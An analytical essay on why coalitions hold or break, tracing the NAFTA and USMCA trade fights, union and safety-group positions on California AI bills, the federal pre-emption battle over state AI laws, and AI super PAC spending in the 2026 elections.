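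A group can therefore care a lot about defeating an agreement and still leave the coalition for a small concession, because the coalition might win without it or lose with it. A member has more reason to stay if its departure would do more damage to the coalition's chances. If leaving cut the chance of defeating the agreement from 40% to 10%, the concession would have to be worth more than 33 points to justify leaving.

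The group must also consider whether anyone will enforce the concession. If the concession is worth 30 points when enforced and the group sees a 40% chance of enforcement, its expected value is 12 points, which is too little even in the first case.

The growers had the most to gain from a separate deal, because a citrus farmer who fears competition from Mexican oranges has no need to defeat NAFTA if the government protects citrus. Coalition members with a pocketbook motive would be expected to drop their opposition when a concession covers their own industry.

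The AFL-CIO also wanted to protect jobs, but its members worked in so many industries that no single exemption would have satisfied it. It expected little from the labour agreement because enforcement was weak. It was the most powerful opponent, so its departure would have badly damaged the coalition's chances.

The Environmental Defense Fund and its allies supported NAFTA for environmental rather than financial reasons. By September they thought NAFTA with the side agreement was better for the environment than no NAFTA, so they no longer shared the goal of defeating it.

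Public Citizen and the Sierra Club stayed opposed because the side agreement did not address their main objection. The agreement dealt with countries that failed to enforce their own laws, but it kept the NAFTA provisions that let trade officials rule against American laws. Wallach told the senators that written definitions of some disputed terms would have fully settled one of her concerns. So a group that cares about the public interest may also accept a concession if it addresses the harm the group is trying to prevent.

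Clinton had little to offer the nationalists, because another international commission would not win over people who objected to international bodies ruling on American laws. But their opposition was poorly organised. *Trade's Progressive Opposition* (2020) examines the membership of American coalitions against trade and finds that right-wing groups made up a very small share of the nearly 6,000 members. Opposition from the right flared up mainly around presidential candidates, such as Perot, Buchanan and later Donald Trump.

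### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The next big fight was over the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a 12-country agreement that Barack Obama's administration negotiated. In 2015 Obama asked Congress for "fast track" authority, which lets a president submit a trade agreement for a yes-or-no vote without amendments. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Why Democrats Should Think Twice About Voting for TPP* compares his efforts to win over the last dozen or so undecided members with Clinton's in 1993.

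Obama won fast-track authority, but Congress never voted on the TPP, and Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. The coalition was not the only reason the agreement failed. Frieden notes that in 2016, for the first time in at least 75 years, major candidates for both parties' presidential nominations campaigned against trade.

Environmental groups continued to disagree about whether to accept trade agreements in return for environmental rules. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee examined the positions that 32 groups took between 2002 and 2023 and found that those with extensive ties to international environmental organisations were more likely to support such deals. Lee argues that these ties help a group find out when a country breaks the rules and press governments to act, so the same rules are worth more to it than to less connected groups.

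Such ties may not be the cause, because groups that like to work through institutions might both form them and accept deals. But Lee's explanation fits some cases that political access does not explain. The Sierra Club, for example, lobbied on an average of 96 bills a year, more than the groups that often supported these deals, and still tended to oppose them.

### Whether compensation reduced opposition

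Since 1962 the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme has offered retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to imports. If this help satisfied the people who feared for their jobs, unions should have become less hostile to trade agreements.

The offer of retraining didn't win unions over in 1993, when Donahue told senators that no such promise would bring back the jobs lost to NAFTA. In June 2015 the AFL-CIO even urged House Democrats to vote against renewing Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme that funds retraining, because Republican leaders had tied it to fast track and defeating one would stop both. Most did. Republicans then passed fast track separately, and Congress renewed the programme later that month.

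Unions have a reason to value compensation less than their members do, because a union loses dues and bargaining power when a factory closes, however well the government treats the workers. The unions' opposition therefore doesn't show that Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to change workers' minds. *Trade as Villain* (Ballard-Rosa, Goldstein and Rudra, 2021) cites several researchers who argue that attitudes to trade depend on how much governments compensate those who lose from it, but that argument concerns compensation in general and doesn't establish what this programme achieved.

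Compensation may have helped persuade some politicians. Esteban Torres, a California Democrat who had opposed NAFTA, changed sides after Clinton agreed to Torres's plan for a development bank. The bank would pay for environmental projects on the border and help American workers who lost their jobs because of NAFTA. The Christian Science Monitor reports that several other members mentioned the bank when they announced their support. It is hard to say whether the environmental spending or the help for workers mattered more, and some members may have wanted a respectable reason for a decision they had already made.

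### The AFL-CIO changes sides

Trump renegotiated NAFTA as the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which the three governments signed in November 2018. The AFL-CIO opposed it at first. In April 2019 its president, Richard Trumka, said he doubted that Mexico would enforce the labour reforms it had promised, as Business Recorder's *US labor opposes USMCA in current form* (2019) reports.

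Democrats had won control of the House by then, so Trump needed their votes. After they negotiated changes, the AFL-CIO endorsed the agreement on 10 December 2019, provided the final text matched what it had been told. Trumka called it an agreement that "working people can proudly support". The new version included enforceable labour standards and a process for inspecting factories accused of breaking them.

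The bakery workers' union, BCTGM, obtained a provision for its own industry. The union says it worked with the AFL-CIO and congressional leaders to have the USMCA name Mexico's industrial baking industry as a priority for enforcement (BCTGM, 2019). This was in addition to the general labour rules, so the union did not have to abandon other workers to get it.

Other members of the old coalition were not satisfied. People's World's *Over Machinists' objections, AFL-CIO backs revised 'New NAFTA' pact* reports that the Machinists' union objected to the AFL-CIO's endorsement. The Sierra Club also opposed the agreement, partly because it did nothing about climate change. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.–Mexico–Canada Agreement* called the labour and environmental changes a significant improvement on the earlier draft, but "Band-Aids on a fundamentally flawed agreement". Nine days after the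 endorsement, the House passed the USMCA by 385 to 41.

Stronger enforcement made the concession worth more to the AFL-CIO than the one it had refused in 1993. The AFL-CIO also had less to gain from defeating the agreement, because a no vote in 2019 would have left the original NAFTA in force unless Trump withdrew from it, whereas a no vote in 1993 would have meant no NAFTA. It might have rejected the same terms in 2019 if the alternative had been no agreement at all.

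It is also unclear how far the unions were acting to protect jobs. Stronger unions in Mexico would help Mexican workers, but they would also raise wages there and so give American firms less reason to move. *Trade's Progressive Opposition* finds evidence of both motives. Unions were more likely to oppose trade when foreign competition threatened their members, but they also opposed agreements with countries that had weak labour rights and posed little competitive threat. Concern for foreign workers would explain that opposition, though unions may also have wanted to avoid setting a precedent for agreements with stronger competitors.

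### Blocking a measure and passing a law

The opponents of NAFTA could vote against it together even though they could not have agreed on a replacement. Donahue said the AFL-CIO would enthusiastically support a different agreement that protected jobs, workers' rights and the environment. A nationalist who objected to international rules would have opposed that agreement too.

Gould, Lewis and Roberts (2004), in *Blue-Green Coalitions*, describe the same problem in the alliance of unions and environmentalists that protested against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999. They call it a "short-term marriage of convenience" against something both sides strongly opposed. Eighteen months later, the alliance was deeply divided over the Bush administration's energy policy.

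A coalition that wants to pass a law has to settle such disagreements first, which makes it harder to form. Groups that want AI restricted could unite against a bill that removes existing limits even if they disagree about what those limits should be. To pass AI safety regulation, they would have to agree on which developers to cover, what tests to require and who should enforce them.

Once members have agreed on a bill, though, separate deals may be less of a threat. The AFL-CIO could get factory inspections only if the whole USMCA passed, so it had to support the rest of the agreement. If a bill combined safety tests for AI models with limits on using software to dismiss workers, a union that wanted the limits would have a reason to support the tests. It would lose that reason if legislators offered to pass the limits as a separate bill.

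## Unions and AI safety bills in California

Since 2024, California's legislature has passed bills that set AI safety rules for developers and workplace AI rules for employers. Unions took positions on both kinds, so their record helps show whether groups that defend their members' jobs also campaign against severe harm from AI. Their first big fight over AI was about contracts, during the Hollywood strikes of 2023.

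### What the Hollywood strikes won

Screenwriters went on strike over pay and AI in May 2023, and actors did the same in July. The Writers Guild of America, with about 11,500 members, reached a deal in September. SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors and other performers, reached one in November.

The writers' main worry was that studios would use AI to pay them less. Writers earn less for rewriting a script than for writing a new one, so a studio could have had a chatbot write a bad draft and then hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Under the 2023 contract, AI-generated text doesn't count as a script, so the studio must pay the writer as if the draft didn't exist. Studios also can't force writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they receive was generated by AI. The union did not win a ban on training AI on its members' scripts, though it reserved the right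 to object.

The actors' contract covers digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. A studio needs the actor's consent to make a replica and must describe how it will use the replica. If the replica does work that the actor would otherwise have done on set, the studio pays the actor for those days. Studios can create digital performers who aren't based on any particular actor, but they have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

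Both contracts consist of workplace AI rules, not AI safety regulation.

### Why a union can organise more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often gets its way against a public with more at stake in total. If a campaign succeeds, everyone on its side benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Each person is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, especially when each has little to gain.

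Suppose a contract term is worth $3,000 a year to each of 10,000 writers, or $30 million in total, while a safety law is worth $10 a year to each of 39 million Californians, or $390 million. The public has 13 times as much at stake, but hardly anyone would give up an evening to gain $10 a year.

A writer might stay at home too, since one more picketer will rarely decide a strike. Olson argued that large unions overcome this by giving members separate reasons to take part. The Writers Guild, for example, can discipline members who work for a studio during a strike. Californians who want safer AI have no organisation that can give them reasons of this kind.

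Olson's argument suggests that AI safety regulation will have few organised supporters, but a few small groups have campaigned for it anyway, and their staff may do so because they think it important. These groups can draft a bill and find experts to defend it, but they lack the mass membership that unions have. A union's endorsement is therefore valuable to them even if safety is not the union's priority.

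### Who backed SB 1047

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent severe harm from the most advanced AI models. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

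Five labour organisations supported the bill: SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, and the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state branch of the AFL-CIO. AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 employees of AI companies also supported it. Government Technology lists Meta, OpenAI and the industry group Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, urged a veto.

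The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the vote record published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), which opposed the bill.

Fear for members' jobs doesn't easily explain all of this union support. Ironworkers had little reason to fear chatbots, which can't do their physical work. They may have supported the bill because it also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that could bring construction jobs. Unions also back each other's causes because they expect help in return, so an endorsement doesn't always mean that members care about the subject.

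### What the actors said they wanted

SAG-AFTRA had just fought to protect its members from AI, so its support for SB 1047 is especially informative. In 2024 it also campaigned for two state bills on digital replicas. As SAG-AFTRA describes them, AB 2602 restricts contracts that let an employer use a replica in place of an actor's own work, and AB 1836 requires the consent of a dead performer's estate.

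Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). He said the bill would protect all performers, including those outside the union. His concern extended beyond the union's members, but it was still for one occupation rather than the whole country.

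SB 1047 offered performers nothing comparable. According to *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), the actors' union and the National Organization for Women saw strategic value in joining the coalition, even though the bill wasn't designed to address their main concerns. The women's organisation argued that AI's dangers would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups. Its president, Christian Nunes, also saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

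Hollywood celebrities, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, wrote their own letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. They said that SB 1047 was about protecting everyone, not artists in particular. So the actors cited jobs and likeness rights in support of the replica bills, and public safety in support of SB 1047.

The celebrities' statements don't prove their motives, since anyone lobbying a governor has a reason to talk about the public good. The timing of their appeal is better evidence. Newsom signed both replica bills at the union's headquarters in September 2024, while he was still deciding on SB 1047. The celebrities thanked him for those laws and asked him to sign SB 1047 too. If they had wanted only to protect their own work, they could have stopped lobbying once he signed the replica bills.

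Still, signing a letter takes little effort, and celebrities can better afford to lose work than most actors can. It's unclear whether ordinary members would have supported SB 1047 if it had meant giving up AB 2602.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky.

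None of his reasons concerned jobs. He mentioned "disruptions in the workforce" only as one of the current risks other bills had addressed that year. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence.

TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that the state promised two sets of talks after the veto. AI experts would help develop safeguards, while academics, unions and businesses would discuss how to use generative AI at work. Safety groups and unions could now press their demands separately.

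### One bill signed and another vetoed

In 2025 the legislature sent Newsom a narrower safety bill, SB 53, and a workplace bill, SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act.

| | SB 53 | SB 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Employers that use automated systems to make or assist decisions about workers |
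| Main requirements | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents | Tell workers about the systems, have a person review decisions to discipline or dismiss, and let workers see their data |
| Union support | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the Iron Workers | Sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters |
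| Outcome | Signed on 29 September 2025 | Vetoed on 13 October 2025 |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but doesn't set a standard for them to meet. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a kind listed in the bill, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

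Wiener weakened the bill further during the year to reduce opposition. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CalChamber still wanted amendments, including more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents.

Governor Newsom had good reason to sign SB 53. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that his office had helped to shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). The bill also followed the recommendations of an expert group he had set up after vetoing SB 1047 (Economic Security Project, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would formalise what the company and many of its competitors already did.

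SB 7 would have affected far more organisations, and its opponents included local governments as well as businesses. CalChamber's *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025) lists objections that include the number of notices employers would have to send and the cost of extra human resources staff. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2025) replied in a letter to Newsom that the bill would only ensure human oversight of the decisions that matter most to workers, not ban the technology.

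Newsom sided with employers when he vetoed SB 7. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the analysis of a later bill, he criticised SB 7 for "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to barring employers from using customer ratings as the main input to an automated system, because they might use the ratings to reward good workers. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he also thought forthcoming privacy regulations already addressed some of the same issues.

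In 2024 Newsom signed the workplace rules that actors wanted and vetoed the main safety bill. In 2025 he signed a safety bill, SB 53, and vetoed a workplace bill. These decisions don't show that he favoured safety over labour in 2025, because SB 53 would probably also cost most businesses less than the workplace bill. He might have signed a narrower workplace bill that year, and he might have vetoed a safety bill with mandatory audits.

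The California case also does not show that a group leaves a coalition once it gets what it wants. In trade politics, a group had a reason to leave when it could get a concession only by abandoning its allies. California's unions apparently did not have to make that choice, because the bills came up separately. The California Federation of Labor Unions could support SB 53 without risking SB 7, but for the same reason it could not count on SB 53's supporters to help get SB 7 signed.

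SAG-AFTRA and UFCW backed SB 1047, but the committee's analysis does not list them among SB 53's supporters. The actors may have lost interest after winning their own laws, but it is equally possible that they saw less need to campaign for a weaker bill or were content to leave it to the federation.

### What the unions won in 2026

Unions put far more pressure on Newsom in 2026. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) reports that they presented him with nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. This fits Olson's argument, since an organised group can offer or withhold something a politician wants, which the public can't easily do.

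The most important bill was SB 947, a new version of the No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on 30 September. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, an employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel files. The employer must also give the worker written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

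It's hard to tell how much the unions' pressure mattered, because the bill had also changed. It no longer required employers to notify workers before using a system, and the rule on customer ratings that Newsom had criticised was gone. Business opponents thought the bill had got worse in other respects, and complained that it undid many amendments they had won to SB 7.

Several of the other new laws protect particular occupations. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists them with their sponsors:

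| Law | What it does | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 928 | Forbids the California State University to replace faculty with AI | Faculty union |
| AB 2148 | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people | Teachers' union |
| AB 1979 | Keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals | Nurses' union |
| AB 1609 | Gives customers a right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes | Communications workers' union |

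Each union sponsored a law about its own members' work, as citrus growers sought protection for citrus in the NAFTA debate. This is consistent with a pocketbook motive, although the laws may also benefit students, patients and customers. Unlike the growers, the unions campaigned for one another's bills as a package, so a union whose law was signed early still had a reason to help the others.

Most of the package does little to stop employers from replacing people with AI, although the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, described it as a win against "AI taking over our jobs and workplaces". SB 947 covers employers' use of software to judge workers but not to do their work. Another new law, SB 951, requires employers to give more information about layoffs caused by AI but doesn't prevent the layoffs. Only the laws for university faculty and school staff clearly forbid replacement, and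 both cover public institutions.

SB 947 also benefits unions as organisations. A union can waive the law in a contract that includes its own protections against management by algorithm, which gives employers a reason to bargain. The law also restricts software that predicts workers' behaviour, some of which estimates how likely a group of workers is to unionise.

Every AI law that the federation celebrated on 30 September concerned the workplace. The federation had supported SB 53 a year earlier, so it evidently has some interest in AI safety regulation, but it used its influence over Newsom's presidential hopes to get workplace AI rules.

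### Interests that unions and safety groups share

Unions and safety groups might still have lasting reasons to work together. Both want companies to disclose more about AI, whistleblowers to be protected, and someone to be legally responsible when AI causes harm. If they need each other to get these things, a single concession is less likely to separate them.

They agree on these principles, but the laws they have won do different things. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risks, which does little for a warehouse worker. Under SB 947, a dismissed worker learns what data an automated system used about her, but that is of little use to a researcher who studies biological weapons. SB 951 may come closer to serving both, because reports of AI layoffs would help unions bargain and help the public judge what AI is doing to the economy.

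SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Few of the federation's members are likely to do that work. Wiener also removed contractors from the protection, which excludes the outside testers and auditors who might be the first to notice a danger. Unions have reason to care, because many of the workers they want to organise are contractors, and SB 947 does cover contractors. Restoring contractors' protection in SB 53 would be a natural joint demand.

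Safety groups and unions may both be interested in legal liability, but for different reasons. Safety groups want developers to be more careful. A union might support the same rule because it makes AI more expensive and so slows its spread, or because an injured member could sue. But SB 53 penalizes a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the law's reporting rules or the developer's own published plan, while SB 947 makes employers liable for penalties and damages.

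Shared opponents may do more than shared principles to hold unions and AI safety groups together. CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed or demanded changes to both SB 53 and SB 947. Groups that repeatedly face the same lobbyists have a reason to share information and support each other. But about 50 organisations registered against SB 947, including grocers, truckers, hospitals, counties and Uber, while fewer than ten opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended. A safety group that joined the unions on workplace rules would make opponents of most of the state's employers, who otherwise have little reason to oppose rules for a handful of AI developers.

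This may be why unions have supported safety groups' bills more than the reverse. Three labour organisations registered in favour of SB 53, but none of the supporters named in the analysis of SB 947 focuses mainly on catastrophic risk. That list is incomplete, so some safety groups may have supported the bill. TechEquity Action, which campaigns on the effects of the technology industry, and the labour federation supported both bills.

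In health care, the concerns of unions and AI safety groups overlap only partly. A nurse who wants people to make clinical decisions may be protecting her job, her patients or both, and a safety group could easily agree with her. But if a hospital's AI system gave bad advice that harmed patients one at a time, SB 53 would not treat it as a catastrophic risk, no matter how many died over the years, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people.

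## The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

Congress could override California's AI laws through federal pre-emption, which prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. This could cancel both SB 53's safety rules and the unions' workplace rules. Republican leaders tried to impose a broad version in 2025, and groups that wanted very different state laws worked together to stop them.

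### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, the ban would have stopped more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that nearly 100 state AI laws were already in force.

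As part of the budget bill, the ban could pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. But every provision in a budget bill passed this way has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws doesn't do that directly. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz of Texas chairs, therefore tied the ban to broadband funding. Under the committee's text of 5 June, $500 million in new federal money would go only to states that held off on regulating AI for ten years.

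A state could keep its AI laws by turning down the money, so this was no longer strictly pre-emption. An equal share would have been $10 million per state, or $1 million a year over the decade, which California could easily do without. But Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans thought the measure put popular internet grants at risk. A rural state with poor connections would have found those grants much harder to give up.

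### Who opposed it

Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents of the proposed moratorium. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, adds unions, consumer and civil rights groups, and faith-based organisations.

| Opponents | Main reason | Motive |
|---|---|---|
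| State officials of both parties | States should keep the power to make their own laws | Neither |
| Child-safety campaigners | Technology companies could go on harming children | Sociotropic |
| Musicians and actors | State laws stop others from copying their voices and likenesses | Pocketbook |
| Unions | States are where they can win workplace AI rules | Pocketbook |
| Religious conservatives | Families need protection from harmful technology | Sociotropic |
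| AI safety groups | Companies would escape accountability for their products | Sociotropic |

The entries for unions and religious conservatives are inferences from what those groups had at stake. The other entries are based on what the groups, or politicians speaking for them, said at the time, as reported in WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* and by Hendrix.

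An official could oppose the moratorium to defend state authority without wanting any limits on AI. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's first-term press secretary, led the Republican governors against it while supporting the rest of his budget bill. Many state officials also said they wanted to protect consumers, which is a sociotropic reason.

The child-safety campaigners included parents whose children had died as a result of online harms. A new law could not help those children, so these parents were presumably trying to protect other people's. Other parents may have wanted to protect their own children, which is a personal motive but not a financial one.

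Performers had money at stake, since a studio or record company that can copy a performer's voice may not need to hire her. But a performer may also object to a copy that doesn't reduce her income, simply because it is her voice.

### The exemptions for children and artists

Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, the home of the country music industry, and has campaigned for children's safety online. She opposed the moratorium from the start, but at the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a weaker version. This version would have lasted five years instead of ten and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. It kept the link to broadband money, as Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

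The exemptions were a separate deal, like the protections for citrus and sugar in the NAFTA debate. They were meant to satisfy two groups of opponents and offered almost nothing to unions or AI safety groups.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed removing the moratorium altogether, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz himself voted for removal, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

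The outcome was much less certain than that vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, and four of their senators, including Blackburn, had openly opposed the moratorium. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, those four would have removed it by 51 votes to 49. If Blackburn had kept her deal and nobody else had changed sides, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and the amendment to remove the moratorium would have failed on the tie. Cruz said afterwards that the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support. Once she abandoned the deal, other Republicans had little reason to defend a measure that was going to lose.

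Blackburn's main public objection was to the wording. The compromise exempted certain kinds of law, but critics said that states still couldn't have enforced any AI rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued in court that a child-safety law placed such a burden. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the text might lead to many lawsuits. As with NAFTA's labour agreement, the concession was worth less because nobody could be sure it would work.

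She also pointed out that Congress had not passed its own protections for children or artists, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and the No Fakes Act, a bill on digital copies of people. In a statement that Hendrix quotes, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". This suggests that the groups she was trying to satisfy had rejected the deal. They had good reason to reject it in their own interest, so they needn't have acted out of loyalty to unions or AI safety groups.

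Blackburn may have had other reasons. She announced a run for governor of Tennessee that August, and most Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Cruz blamed "outside interests", including China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but did not list the Republican state officials.

### The case for a single standard

Supporters of pre-emption also appeal to the good of the country. They argue that differing state laws slow American AI companies and make it harder for them to compete with China. TechNet, a trade association, said a pause on state AI laws would help Congress and technology companies develop a national framework. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI Factions* that the main donors to the industry's campaign committees believe AI will bring abundance and regulation protects companies that are already large.

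Large companies can benefit from regulation because much of the cost of following a law doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose 20 states pass different laws and each requires $50,000 of legal work. The $1 million total would hardly matter to OpenAI, but it could use up a start-up's annual budget. Under a single national law, both would pay $50,000. A developer also usually releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators.

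These arguments support a national standard, but the 2025 moratorium didn't include one. It would have stopped states from enforcing their rules while Congress had passed little on AI beyond a law against sexually explicit deepfakes. The point about start-ups also doesn't apply to most of SB 53, whose main duties fall only on large developers.

Some supporters of the moratorium also had money at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that it was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't show that either side's arguments about the country are insincere.

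### The executive order

Republican leaders tried again later in 2025 to get pre-emption through Congress, but failed. In December Trump issued an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption law that would exempt state child-safety laws, an exemption Cruz had also offered.

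A president can't cancel a state law by order. Congress can override state laws, and federal agencies can do so only with powers Congress has given them. The order's effect therefore depends mostly on winning lawsuits and on states' fear of losing money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (October 2026) describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

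The White House also pressured individual legislators. Early in 2026 it urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia publicly defied the administration, criticised the AI industry's campaign money, and in June won his race for a state Senate seat. His case shows that Republicans who defend state laws may want AI regulated, as well as wanting states to have the power to do it.

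### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Lori Trahan and her House colleague Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year. SB 53 requires no audits, so on this point the federal rules would be stricter than California's.

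The draft thus offered AI safety groups something that the 2025 moratorium had not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that at least one of them still thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says that unions and consumer advocates objected to the plan and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

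The draft was about AI development, so California's limits on dismissing workers by algorithm, which apply to employers who use AI, would probably have survived. A union that cared only about its members' jobs seemingly had little to lose, yet the unions objected. They may have feared that companies would persuade a court to read "development" broadly, or that a three-year freeze would make a wider one easier to pass later. Or they may have wanted states to keep regulating dangerous models for the public's sake, and the objection alone isn't enough to tell which.

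### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the pre-emption dispute set up super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, launched in August 2025. Andreessen Horowitz co-founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

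The Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its first $20 million in February, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. The company said Public First Action opposed freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Anthropic might also gain commercially from rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. But OpenAI could gain from the same rules, and its president funds the other side, so the interests of large developers can't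 fully explain the split.

The groups that favour stronger rules had spent $44.4 million on federal candidates by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million for the industry's side, according to figures Gage takes from a campaign finance tracker. The $44.4 million includes spending by committees outside the Public First network. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

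The table shows some of the main contests, which are for House seats unless marked. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
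| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | None reported | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
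| Colorado 8th | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

Estimates for some races vary. Those for South Carolina range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, apparently because the trackers count different committees and dates.

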